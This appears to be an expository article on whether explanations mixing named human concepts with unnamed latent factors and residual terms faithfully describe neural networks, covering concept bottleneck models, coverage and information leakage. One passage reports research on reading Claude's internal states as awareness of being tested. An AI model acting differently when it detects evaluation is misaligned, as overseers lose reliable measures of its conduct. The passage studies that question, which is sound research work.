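# Faithfulness of explanations that mix human concepts with unnamed latent factors

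## Named concepts, unnamed factors and what is left over

A neural network turns an input, such as an X-ray or a sentence, into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers inside it come without labels. Concept-based explanation, a branch of AI research, tries to describe those numbers in terms people already use. Such an explanation might credit a diagnosis of severe arthritis to an internal value that tracks bone spurs. Ordinary terms seldom account for the whole output, so researchers add internal factors that they can measure but have no name for, a remainder that they have not broken down, or both. The resulting mixed explanation credits the output partly to named concepts and partly to something without a name. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, which is harder to judge when nobody can describe some of the explanation's parts.

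### States, directions and logits

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and produces another. The list a layer produces is the model's internal state at that layer, and each entry is the output of one artificial neuron. In a large language model, the list has thousands of entries for each word or word fragment.

A model's internal state is a list of numbers. Just as three numbers can give a point in a room, a longer list can give a point in a space with more dimensions, so researchers speak of directions in a model's state. A direction is also a list of numbers. To score a state against a direction, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. For example, the state (2, 1, 3) and the direction (0.5, −1, 1) give 1 − 1 + 3 = 3. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a common way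 to find the direction for a concept. Researchers collect images that show the concept and images that do not, record the model's internal state for each, and train a simple classifier to separate the two groups. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary represents the concept.

Directions have an advantage over single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the evidence suggests that directions carry more of the meaning. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists how far models encode concepts as directions among the field's unanswered questions. A method that looks only for directions would miss any factor stored in another form.

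The last step of many networks is the same multiply-and-add. Each possible answer has its own list of weights, and the state's score against that list is the answer's logit, the raw score that the model later converts into a probability. In the notation of Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report on the language model Steerling-8B, the logit for an answer y is

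ℓ_y = h · W_y

where h is the internal state and W_y holds the weights for y. For a yes-or-no question one logit is enough, and the model answers yes when it is above zero. The formula has a useful consequence. Anyone who splits h into pieces that add up to h has also split the logit, because each piece times W_y gives an amount of its own and the amounts sum exactly to the total.

An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or internal variable, made to see what happens to the output. Examples include blanking out a word, or setting one internal variable to a new value and letting the rest of the calculation run.

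### The concept bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model has human concepts built into it. Its first stage, g, turns the input x into a short list of concept values, and its second stage, f, turns those values into the answer, f(g(x)). Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea under its present name and tried it on two tasks. For knee X-rays, the first stage estimated ten clinical features, including bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and the second graded the severity of arthritis on a four-level scale. For bird photographs, the first stage predicted 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour, and the second used them to choose one of 200 species. To convert an ordinary network, they only had to resize one layer to have one neuron per concept and add a training penalty for each neuron that strayed from its concept's label.

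The second stage receives only the concept values, so two X-rays with the same ten values get the same grade, whatever else differs between them. If the second stage is also a weighted sum, anyone can read the explanation from its weights. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) illustrates this with a model that recognises cats. The model computes one value for "whiskers" and one for "tail", then multiplies each value by its weight to get that concept's contribution to the "cat" score.

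The design also makes intervention simple. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can overwrite that value, and the second stage recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted values with true ones, and correcting two of the ten features cut the typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. In most of the bird models, the concept variables were raw scores with no fixed value for "present", so the researchers set each corrected score to its 95th percentile in the training data if the attribute was present and to its 5th if it was absent.

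This kind of intervention changes the model's estimate but nothing in the world. Raising a model's value for "swelling" could well raise the arthritis grade, because swelling and arthritis tend to occur together, even though making a healthy knee swell would not give it arthritis.

Whether a variable represents the concept it is named after depends on how the model was trained. Koh and colleagues trained some models to predict the concept labels and the final answer at the same time, with a setting for how much weight the labels got relative to the answer. When this weight was too low on the X-ray task, the variables matched their labels less closely, and replacing them with the true values made the model's grades slightly less accurate. A variable can also carry information that its name does not describe, which researchers call leakage.

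### Why a fixed list runs out

In those first tests, the bottleneck reduced accuracy little, if at all. The best X-ray model had a slightly lower error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441), and the best bird model misidentified the species 19.9% of the time, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. But both tasks suited the design. Radiologists use the same ten features when they grade a knee, and the researchers had used majority votes to give all training photographs of a bird species the same attributes.

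Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, deliberately shortened the concept lists. On a task with 50 kinds of animal, cutting the list from 85 concepts to 9 lowered the accuracy of a strict bottleneck from 92.3% to 68.2%, while an ordinary network reached 92.5%. On the birds, going from 112 concepts to 22 lowered the bottleneck's accuracy from 69.6% to 47.9%, compared with 64.8% for the ordinary network. Misread concepts explain only part of the loss in accuracy, since a linear classifier given the true values of the nine animal concepts reached only 76.2%. A more flexible classifier might have done somewhat better, but much of what distinguishes the animals was in the images and not covered by the nine concepts.

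The effect of leaving information out of an explanation depends on the task, and even a small omission can make the rest useless for prediction. Yeh and colleagues give an example equivalent to tossing several coins and asking whether the number of heads is odd. Someone who knows every toss can answer correctly, but can do no better than guess if one toss is missing.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the condition for a complete list as

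I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

A concept list is complete if, once the concept values C are known, the input X holds almost no further information about the answer Y. Espinosa Zarlenga calls incomplete lists "the norm" outside the laboratory. Labelling every concept on every example is expensive, and it is hard to foresee which concepts a future task will need. A list without "scales" works for many animals but fails on reptiles. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reproduces the problem with robots whose correct label depends on the shape of their feet, a feature missing from the concept list. Automatic pipelines lower the cost of labelling by using a language model to propose concepts, but they can only propose concepts that can be put into words. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that the resulting models still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks in their own developers' tests. Debot and Marra also consider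 a fully sufficient list often infeasible.

Researchers have responded by allowing unnamed information into explanations. Some give the model a side channel, a path to the answer that bypasses the named concepts. Others leave the model as it is and analyse it afterwards with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Both approaches produce explanations in which some parts have no description.

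### Three kinds of part

Guide Labs define a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a description of what the variable represents. In a mixed explanation, a named concept has both, while an unnamed factor has a variable but no accepted description. The leftover term has neither, because nobody has divided it into variables.

Steerling-8B keeps the three apart by design. It rebuilds its internal state as a sum,

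h = k + u + ε

where k collects the named concepts, u collects the unnamed factors, and ε is whatever remains of the state after subtracting the other two. The logit splits the same way:

ℓ_y = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

Researchers can study an unnamed factor on its own. They can record its value for thousands of inputs, gather the inputs where it is highest, and measure how the logit changes when they switch it off or double it. They can also measure the leftover term's total effect or delete the whole term, but it has no separate variables to change one at a time. Because the leftover term comes from a subtraction, its content depends on what the analyst put into the other two terms, so a longer list of factors will leave a different remainder from the same state.

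The boundaries between named concepts, unnamed factors and what is left over can change. Further analysis may split a leftover term into unnamed factors, and an unnamed factor becomes a named concept once people agree on a description that withstands scrutiny.

The literature's vocabulary obscures these differences, especially the word "residual". Guide Labs use it for the undivided leftover. Marcou and colleagues use it for a set of separate learned variables, 20 in their main experiments. These are unnamed factors, because a user can adjust each one individually. Debot and Marra note that other papers call an entire side channel a residual.

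### Why a factor has no name

Often a factor has no name because nobody has examined it. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) extracts concepts from a trained image model automatically, but a person must then study the images that activate each concept most strongly and write a label, which is impractical for large numbers of concepts. Language models now do much of this labeling, and Guide Labs used them to help build a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Guide Labs warns that a language model can write a fluent label for a grouping that makes no sense, so automatic labels need checking before they are accepted as descriptions.

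Other factors are hard to name because they blend several ideas. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, has neurons that respond both to pictures of spiders and to written references to "Spider-Man", an example cited in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025). The label "spider" would be fair but incomplete. One explanation is superposition, in which a model with more features than dimensions has to represent several features with the same dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that mixed responses alone do not prove superposition. Whatever the cause, an analyst has to separate the ideas before a single name will fit.

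Other factors match no concept that people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for such factors in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. They looked for directions that scored higher along the line of play the program chose than along weaker alternatives, and kept those that seemed to be absent from human games. In one resulting position, most players would capture with a rook and press the attack on an exposed king, but AlphaZero moves its queen away to regroup on the other side of the board. The researchers found the concept difficult to label without oversimplifying it. Even so, after four grandmasters had studied example positions, their moves came closer to AlphaZero's. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people can learn a concept before they have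 a word for it.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that machine concepts of this kind need new words. Their opponents say existing language is enough because a long enough description can cover anything. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may exist, but reply that people can hardly discuss an idea or combine it with others without a short word for it. If they are right, lacking an idea differs mainly in degree from lacking a convenient word for it.

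Hewitt and colleagues are also wary of names that seem to fit, because an accepted description can still be wrong. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single value inside a network that correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues expect this neuron to differ from the human notion of sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has yet worked out.

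The reason a factor is unnamed determines whether it would help a reviewer to inspect it, split it, or learn something new from it. The reviewer can't tell which from the size of the factor's contribution.

### Two cases with the same answer

An invented classifier shows how the parts combine. It answers a yes-or-no question, and it answers yes when the logit is above zero. Two inputs produce these contributions:

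| Contribution to the logit | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | +1.2 | −0.4 |
| Unnamed factor | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Leftover term | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Answer | yes | yes |

The figure for the named concepts is the sum of their contributions, so the −0.4 in case B may include some concepts that count towards yes. The unnamed factor contributes the same amount in both cases, as does the leftover term.

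The classifier answers yes in both cases. The named concepts alone would have produced a yes in case A but a no in case B, where a factor nobody can describe added the +1.1 that changed the answer to yes. A person who saw only the named concepts in case B would therefore see reasons that, on balance, count against the classifier's answer.

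## What makes a partly named explanation faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a developer could train a second program to imitate explanations that people wrote. Its explanations would sound reasonable, but nothing in the training would tie them to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons the model never used.

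An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words its answer supposedly rests on. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system, because the better-looking explanations come with the right answers. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

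Mixed explanations are prone to this confusion because only some of their parts are named. A reader of case B may or may not find the named concepts convincing, but is unlikely to find "unnamed factor, +1.1" either convincing or unconvincing. The reader therefore judges the explanation's plausibility by the named part alone.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the model, so it will differ from what the model does on some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. By that standard, a leftover term does not disqualify an explanation.

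*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also match the model's. Suppose one program adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both output 5,050, so a description of the first program's method correctly predicts the second program's output but is wrong about how the second program works.

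### Five conditions

Guide Labs define faithfulness through conditions that researchers can check. Their basic definition requires agreement and validity. To count as "inherently interpretable", a model must also meet the conditions of nativeness, interpretation and coverage. Guide Labs group nativeness, agreement and validity as causal faithfulness, which concerns a variable's role in producing the output. Interpretation and coverage make up semantic faithfulness, which concerns the descriptions that people read.

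Nativeness means that the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the model's output. A separate program that imitates the model does not meet this condition, however well it predicts the model's answers.

Agreement means that the explanation correctly predicts what an intervention will do:

|Δℓ_y − Δ̂ℓ_y| ≤ ξ

Here Δℓ_y is the change in the logit for answer y that researchers observe when they run the model with the intervention. Δ̂ℓ_y is the change they predict from the explanation's numbers alone, and ξ is the largest error they will accept. In case B, the predicted change from switching off the unnamed factor is −1.1, which would lower the logit from 0.4 to −0.7 and change the answer from yes to no. If the logit actually falls to −0.6, the error is 0.1, so the explanation passes if ξ is 0.2 but fails if ξ is 0.05.

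This test catches explanations that attribute an output to information the model holds but does not use. Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's internal state. A successful probe shows only that the information is there. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cites 2021 work by Elazar and colleagues that found no correlation between how accurately a probe recovered a property and how much the property mattered to the model's task.

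In some models, agreement is guaranteed. If a model computes its logit as a sum of contributions, removing one while holding the others fixed changes the logit by exactly the amount of that contribution, so ξ can be zero. Because this follows from the arithmetic, it is not evidence that the contributions' names are correct.

Only valid interventions count as tests of an explanation. If a variable has never gone above 3 in normal use, setting it to 50 may only show how the model behaves in a state it never learned to handle. Guide Labs requires interventions that the model's training supports. Internal variables must stay within their observed range, and input words can be blanked out only if the model saw blanked-out words in training. An explanation is faithful with respect to a particular set of interventions, so it might correctly predict the effect of switching a factor off but be wrong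 about doubling it.

Interpretation means that each description accurately states what its variable encodes. Coverage means that the variables in the explanation account for at least a chosen fraction ζ of the prediction, and that the explanation reports the remainder. Coverage depends heavily on whether unnamed factors count. In case B, with the named concepts treated as a single block, the absolute values of the contributions sum to 0.4 + 1.1 + 0.3 = 1.8. The named concepts cover 22% of that total, and including the unnamed factor raises coverage to 83%.

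Guide Labs present the five conditions as a guarantee about particular questions and do not claim that people can understand the whole model. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, even this narrower guarantee should be tested. They warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it, and that such models should face the same tests as explanations made after training.

### Three claims in one explanation

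Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three established tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the word "faithful" means an explanation must be accurate about the model's behaviour, but does not specify what the explanation claims. Nobody can judge an explanation's accuracy until its claim is clear.

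Their analysis covers explanations that score or select parts of the input, but mixed explanations have the same problem. The statement that the named concepts explain the yes in case A is true if it means that they are enough to produce a yes, since they contribute +1.2 by themselves. It is false if it means that the yes depends on them, because the other two parts add up to +0.8 and the classifier would have answered yes without them.

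A mixed explanation makes at least three claims, and each can be false while the others are true.

| Claim | Guide Labs' conditions | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| What a variable does | Nativeness, agreement, validity | The explanation credits a factor with +1.1, but switching it off lowers the logit by only 0.3 |
| What the variable means | Interpretation | A variable labelled "bone spur" responds to any bright spot near the joint |
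| How much is left out | Coverage | The explanation reports a small remainder, but most of the logit comes from the leftover term |

Researchers often support one of these claims with evidence for another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* distinguishes instrumental adequacy, where intervening on a variable reliably has the desired effect, from ontological faithfulness, where the variable corresponds to something real in the model's computation. It argues that much research shows only that a method works, then implies that the model "has" the concept in question.

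Guide Labs group coverage with interpretation, but low coverage is not an error in the way a wrong description is. An explanation that accounts for only a tenth of an output is still accurate if it gives that figure, but misleading if it doesn't. Researchers can also measure coverage without knowing what any of the variables mean.

### Readable parts and a readable rule

Debot and Marra distinguish two kinds of interpretability in models with a side channel. A prediction has representation interpretability if the model derives it only from information that people can interpret. A model has functional interpretability if people can follow the rule that turns that information into an answer. Weighted sums, logical rules and small decision trees are the usual examples, although Debot and Marra accept that what counts as easy to follow depends on the user.

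In Debot and Marra's example, a model computes a weighted sum of several named concepts and one unnamed neuron in its side channel. During training, the neuron comes to encode the answer. The model can then ignore the named concepts and take the answer from the neuron. Anyone can see this from the weights, so the model is functionally interpretable, but the one piece of information it used has no name. Debot and Marra also describe the reverse case, in which the neuron carries no information and the model passes its named concepts through a complicated neural network. The prediction then rests only on things people can interpret, but nobody can follow how the model combined them. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) similarly object to explanations that need a complex rule to get from concepts to output, because the rule then needs explaining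 too.

Debot and Marra treat every side channel as uninterpretable, although someone who studied a side-channel neuron might find a description for it. They also assume that each named concept carries only the information its name describes, but other information can leak into the concept.

The model with one decisive neuron also shows a gap in Guide Labs' conditions. The neuron is part of the computation, and switching it off has exactly the predicted effect. Someone could accurately describe it as "the model's answer", and it would then cover the whole output. The explanation would meet all five conditions, but we would learn only that the model answered "arthritis" because it had concluded "arthritis". The model reached that conclusion in steps before the neuron, which the explanation leaves out. It would therefore fail Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, which requires an explanation to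 match the model's intermediate steps at every layer.

### Do unnamed factors rule out faithfulness?

Someone who expects an explanation to give reasons might conclude that a mixed explanation can never be faithful:

- A faithful explanation states the model's reasons.
- Stating a reason means putting it in terms the reader understands.
- Citing an unnamed factor or a leftover term does not do that.
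- So no mixed explanation is faithful.

The conclusion follows only if a faithful explanation must state all of the model's reasons. If stating some of them correctly were enough, the named part of a mixed explanation might be faithful. But requiring all of them would also rule out every explanation simpler than its model, since any such explanation omits something.

A more basic objection is that the argument treats intelligibility and truth as the same thing. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that an explanation has to fit the facts, whereas understanding it also depends on the audience. They even say that a complete list of a network's weights, together with the input, explains why the network classified an image as it did, whether or not anyone can follow it.

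One of their examples comes close to an unnamed factor. An explanation of how a system classifies breast tissue cites a variable v, and the reader does not know what v is. The reader then learns from the system's setup that v stands for tissue that appears white on an X-ray, and replaces v with those words. This makes the explanation easier to understand, but it does not change the model or any of the numbers. If reasons had to be in familiar terms to be faithful, the old explanation would have become faithful when the reader looked up v. Faithfulness would also vary from reader to reader. An explanation that used "osteophyte" for a bone spur would be faithful for a radiologist but not for most patients.

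Defenders of the argument can reply that readers cannot check a claim they do not understand. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez makes a related point against Erasmus and colleagues. An explanation in their sense must be true, but Páez argues that nobody can verify which weights a deep network's hidden layers use, since many different settings would predict equally well. Páez concludes that researchers should give up on explanation in this sense and aim for understanding instead.

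This goes too far for people with direct access to the model, since they can read every weight exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note. The point is more convincing for outsiders, such as someone whose loan application a bank's model has rejected, who has to trust the bank for every number.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Familiar words do not change this. A patient who knows what a bone spur is still cannot tell from the words alone whether the model's "bone spur" variable raised the grade. Checking that requires intervening on the variable, which works just as well when the variable has no name. An unnamed factor's effect can even be easier to verify than a concept's name, since one experiment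 can measure the effect in a given case, while a name has to be accurate across many inputs.

Readers cannot judge whether the unnamed factor is a good, medically relevant reason, or dispute it if it is not. This is a serious loss, but it does not make the explanation false. The argument therefore fails against causal faithfulness, which an explanation can achieve without naming its factors. It does succeed against an explanation that claims to meet all five of Guide Labs' conditions for its unnamed factors, because the conditions require an accurate description and these factors have none.

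That failure may be temporary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms a network learns when it generalises beyond its training data. If they are right, people can eventually work out what many of the unnamed factors are. They present the principle as an assumption the field must make to succeed, not as a finding.

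### The right effect under the wrong name

Guide Labs give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The explanation is causally faithful because it correctly predicts what happens when researchers change the variable, but the label is incomplete. The agreement formula compares only numbers, so it cannot detect this problem.

Automatic descriptions can have the same flaw. In 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which use one language model to turn an internal state into a few English phrases and another to rebuild the state from those phrases. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the state accurately. On three Claude models, the rebuilt states captured roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. But Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence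 can contain enough information to identify a state while misdescribing what the state does.

Šekrst and Geld point to descriptions of Claude as believing it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers made the prompts more realistic, and separately pushed the model's internal state towards and away from awareness of a test. Each time, the measure moved as expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state tracking artificial-looking prompts, or the formatting of benchmark questions, would have moved the same way. The experiments show that something inside the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they don't settle whether it is a belief.

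An intervention is a stricter test of a name when the name predicts a specific result. Šekrst and Geld cite a 2025 experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers suppressed a feature they had labelled "Texas" and replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". A badly wrong label would probably have failed this test. But the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate Claude, so the result does not prove that Claude itself divides its computation the same way.

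Giving a factor the wrong name can do more harm than leaving it unnamed. Readers can see that an unnamed factor needs investigating, but if a factor that reflects gender is labeled "sports", they have no reason to look for gender.

### Right names with tiny coverage

Suppose a model outputs "yes" with a logit of 2.0, of which correctly named concepts contribute 0.1 and the leftover term contributes 1.9. The sum is exact, but the reader learns almost nothing about why the model's output was "yes". Guide Labs call this residual domination and describe the resulting decomposition as "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". Their definition includes a coverage threshold, ζ, to exclude such explanations. It does not specify how high the threshold should be, so two teams could disagree about whether the same explanation passes.

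Named concepts can decide the answer even when they make up a small share of the contributions. Suppose an unnamed factor contributes +3.0, the leftover term −3.1 and the named concepts +0.3, for a total of +0.2. The named concepts make up less than 5% of the contributions by size, but without them the total would be −0.1 and the model would answer no. Coverage is therefore useful for describing what the model mostly computed, but finding out what would have changed the answer requires an intervention.

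### A known effect and an unknown meaning

Suppose the classifier in case B looks for arthritis in knee X-rays, and every valid intervention on the unnamed factor has exactly the predicted effect. This part of the explanation is faithful by Guide Labs' two-condition definition, but the result under their five conditions depends on how the explanation classifies the factor. If the explanation lists the factor among its variables, it fails on interpretation, because the factor has no description. If it counts the factor as part of the remainder, the descriptions may all be accurate, but coverage falls from 83% to 22%. Reports should give both coverage figures, because the factor does the same thing in the model either way.

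Páez, following earlier philosophers, ties understanding to the ability to answer what-if questions. A reader who knows only the factor's effect can answer some of them, such as whether the classifier's answer would have been no without the factor. But the reader cannot tell what the answer would have been if another hospital had taken the X-ray. It would probably have been the same if the factor tracks an early change in the bone that radiologists tend to miss, but could well have been different if the factor tracks a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. The contributions in case B are identical under both readings.

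Under American credit law, a lender that turns down an applicant must give its principal reasons, and under official guidance these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered". According to Shanklin and colleagues, the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and a 2026 change to the rules left the duty to give reasons in place. A notice that cited "factor 218" could describe the model accurately. But the notices are also meant to help applicants correct mistakes and to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their grounds. An applicant could not tell whether "factor 218" reflected an error in their credit record or stood in for their race.

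## Named concepts that carry extra information

A variable's name can be accurate but describe only part of what the variable does. In a concept bottleneck model, the variable for "bone spur" usually holds the model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a spur is present. The training label is either 0 or 1, and people read any score above 0.5 as "present". But the second stage receives the exact score, so differences that people ignore can change the answer, which is how leakage usually works.

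### One score, two facts

Suppose a model predicts whether a knee needs surgery, and "bone spur" is its only concept. In a group of patients who all have spurs, half also have cartilage damage and need surgery. The first stage detects the damage in the image and gives these knees a bone-spur score of 0.97, while the others get 0.91. The second stage calculates the logit for surgery as 100 × (score − 0.94).

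| | No cartilage damage | Cartilage damage |
|---|---|---|
| Bone-spur score | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| How people read the score | present | present |
| Logit for surgery | −3 | +3 |
| Answer | no | yes |
| Logit after a doctor sets the score to 1 | +6 | +6 |
| Answer after the correction | yes | yes |

Both scores correctly indicate a spur, so the concept looks perfectly accurate. But crediting the "yes" to the spur would be misleading, because the patients who don't need surgery have spurs too. If a doctor confirms the spur and sets the score to 1, the results get worse, because the model then recommends surgery for everyone. As with the "sports" variable that also carried information about gender, the explanation passes the agreement test, but the concept's name describes only part of the information it carries.

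Training can produce this arrangement without anyone intending it. A common method minimises the sum of two penalties, one for concept scores that differ from their labels and one for wrong answers. Each penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label or answer. If every knee in the group scored 0.94, the average concept penalty would be 0.0619 and the answer penalty would be 0.693, because the model would give each answer a probability of 0.5. With scores of 0.91 and 0.97, the concept penalty rises slightly to 0.0624, but the answer penalty falls to 0.049. The total is lower, so training pushes the model towards the split scores. A heavier concept penalty would push both scores closer to 1, but the second stage could still tell them apart by multiplying the smaller gap by a larger number.

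### The 2021 experiments

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage can happen even when the first stage is trained without the final answers. Early work had attributed leakage to training both stages together. The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a first stage to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true label for both was "no" on every image, so the labels held no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second stage trained on the scores still distinguished odd from even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

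The scores were informative because some digits look more like a 4 than others, and the scores reflected how far each image lay from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Even meaningless concepts leaked information about the label. For each concept, the researchers cut the space of possible images in two at random and used the side an image fell on as the "concept". With 100 such concepts, the scores predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 92.4% accuracy. Yes-or-no versions of the same concepts reached 78.3%, which is also well above chance. Together, the 100 cuts narrow down where an image lies in that space, even though each one gives little information alone.

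In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Knowing only those two gives 75% accuracy, because the answer is certain when they have the same sign and a guess when they don't. Jointly trained models exceeded 90%, and their scores for the two known concepts also carried information about the third. As a result, the second stage's weights made one known concept look more important than it was in the rule that generated the data.

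The team tried giving the model a spare variable and removing correlations between the concept representations. Neither method reliably removed information about the missing concept from the named ones. The second fell short because two variables can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other.

### Training the stages apart or together

Developers can train the two stages of a concept bottleneck model in three ways.

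| Training | First stage learns from | Second stage learns from | Consequence for leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | concept labels | true concept labels | The second stage never learns to use the extra digits |
| Sequential | concept labels | the first stage's scores | The second stage learns to use whatever extra information the scores happen to hold |
| Joint | concept labels and final answers | the first stage's scores | Errors in the answer also reshape the scores, which can add information |

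Independent training works best against leakage when the model also rounds its concept scores to 0 or 1 before passing them on. Otherwise the second stage still receives 0.91 and 0.97 as different numbers. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the answer. A model with continuous scores was highly accurate, which only leakage could explain, and rounding brought its accuracy back down to about 50%.

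Rounding concepts lowers accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. When Marcou and colleagues shortened their concept lists, the strict bottlenecks, which used rounded concepts, lost a lot of accuracy.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) studied the causes of leakage in models that keep continuous scores in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. Giving the concept labels more weight in joint training reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and too much weight could make training fail. Logits, which have no upper or lower limit, leaked more than scores confined between 0 and 1. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the researchers' example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the biopsy concepts, so the model may store signs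 of spread in its value for "tumour grade". If a doctor then corrected the grade, the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

A second stage that is too simple for the task can also increase leakage. In 7 of 9 comparisons, leakage was higher when the second stage could only compute a weighted sum of the concepts but the correct answer was not a weighted sum. The first stage had in effect computed part of the rule. On such tasks, the weights may be easy to read but apply to scores that no longer mean what their names suggest.

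### Measuring leakage

Leakage may not show up at all in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple 3D shapes, and both identified every concept and every answer correctly. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model remained as accurate as a second stage trained on true concepts, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate.

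To measure leakage directly, they compare the information in the scores with the information in the true labels. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ_i is the model's score, c_i is the true label and y is the answer. I(ĉ_i; y) is how much the score reduces uncertainty about the answer, and H(y) is the initial uncertainty. All the knee patients have a spur, so the true label provides no information about surgery, but surgery can be predicted perfectly from the score. The leakage score is therefore 1, the maximum. A companion measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), applies the same kind of comparison to pairs of concepts.

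Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and the accuracy lost after correcting all the concepts ranged from 0.49, for images of skin lesions, to 0.84. It was 0.72 for bird photographs. CTL is therefore a useful but very incomplete predictor of how a model will respond to corrections.

CTL examines one concept at a time, so it can miss information that only a combination of scores contains. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) measure how much information all the scores together give about the answer once the true concepts are known, written I(y; ĉ | c). They estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then comparing their errors. On artificial data, the estimate generally fell as the researchers reduced the leakage they had built in. However, it also depended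 on the type of classifier and was sometimes negative, although the true quantity cannot be.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a performance-based measure that is above zero when learned concepts predict the answer better than the true concepts do. Its example is a model that stores the name of a basketball team in the variable for "young" because the name helps it predict "male".

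Scores from different papers are not always comparable. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies CTL and ICL to multimodal models, but scales ICL differently from the original formula.

A low CTL score does not by itself show that an explanation is faithful. *Measuring What Matters* reports CTL for four designs, each trained once. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108, and an energy-based design scored 0.002. The energy-based design had almost no leakage because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts are not the reasons for its answer, even if their values carry no extra information.

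### Concepts added to a finished model

Leakage is extra information in a variable whose name is otherwise right. The name can also be wrong from the start, especially when developers add concepts to an existing network. In a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, they freeze the network, train a projection from its internal state to concept scores, and then train a classifier on those scores. Because concept labels for the task itself are rarely available, developers borrow labelled images from elsewhere or use a vision-language model to label the task's own images.

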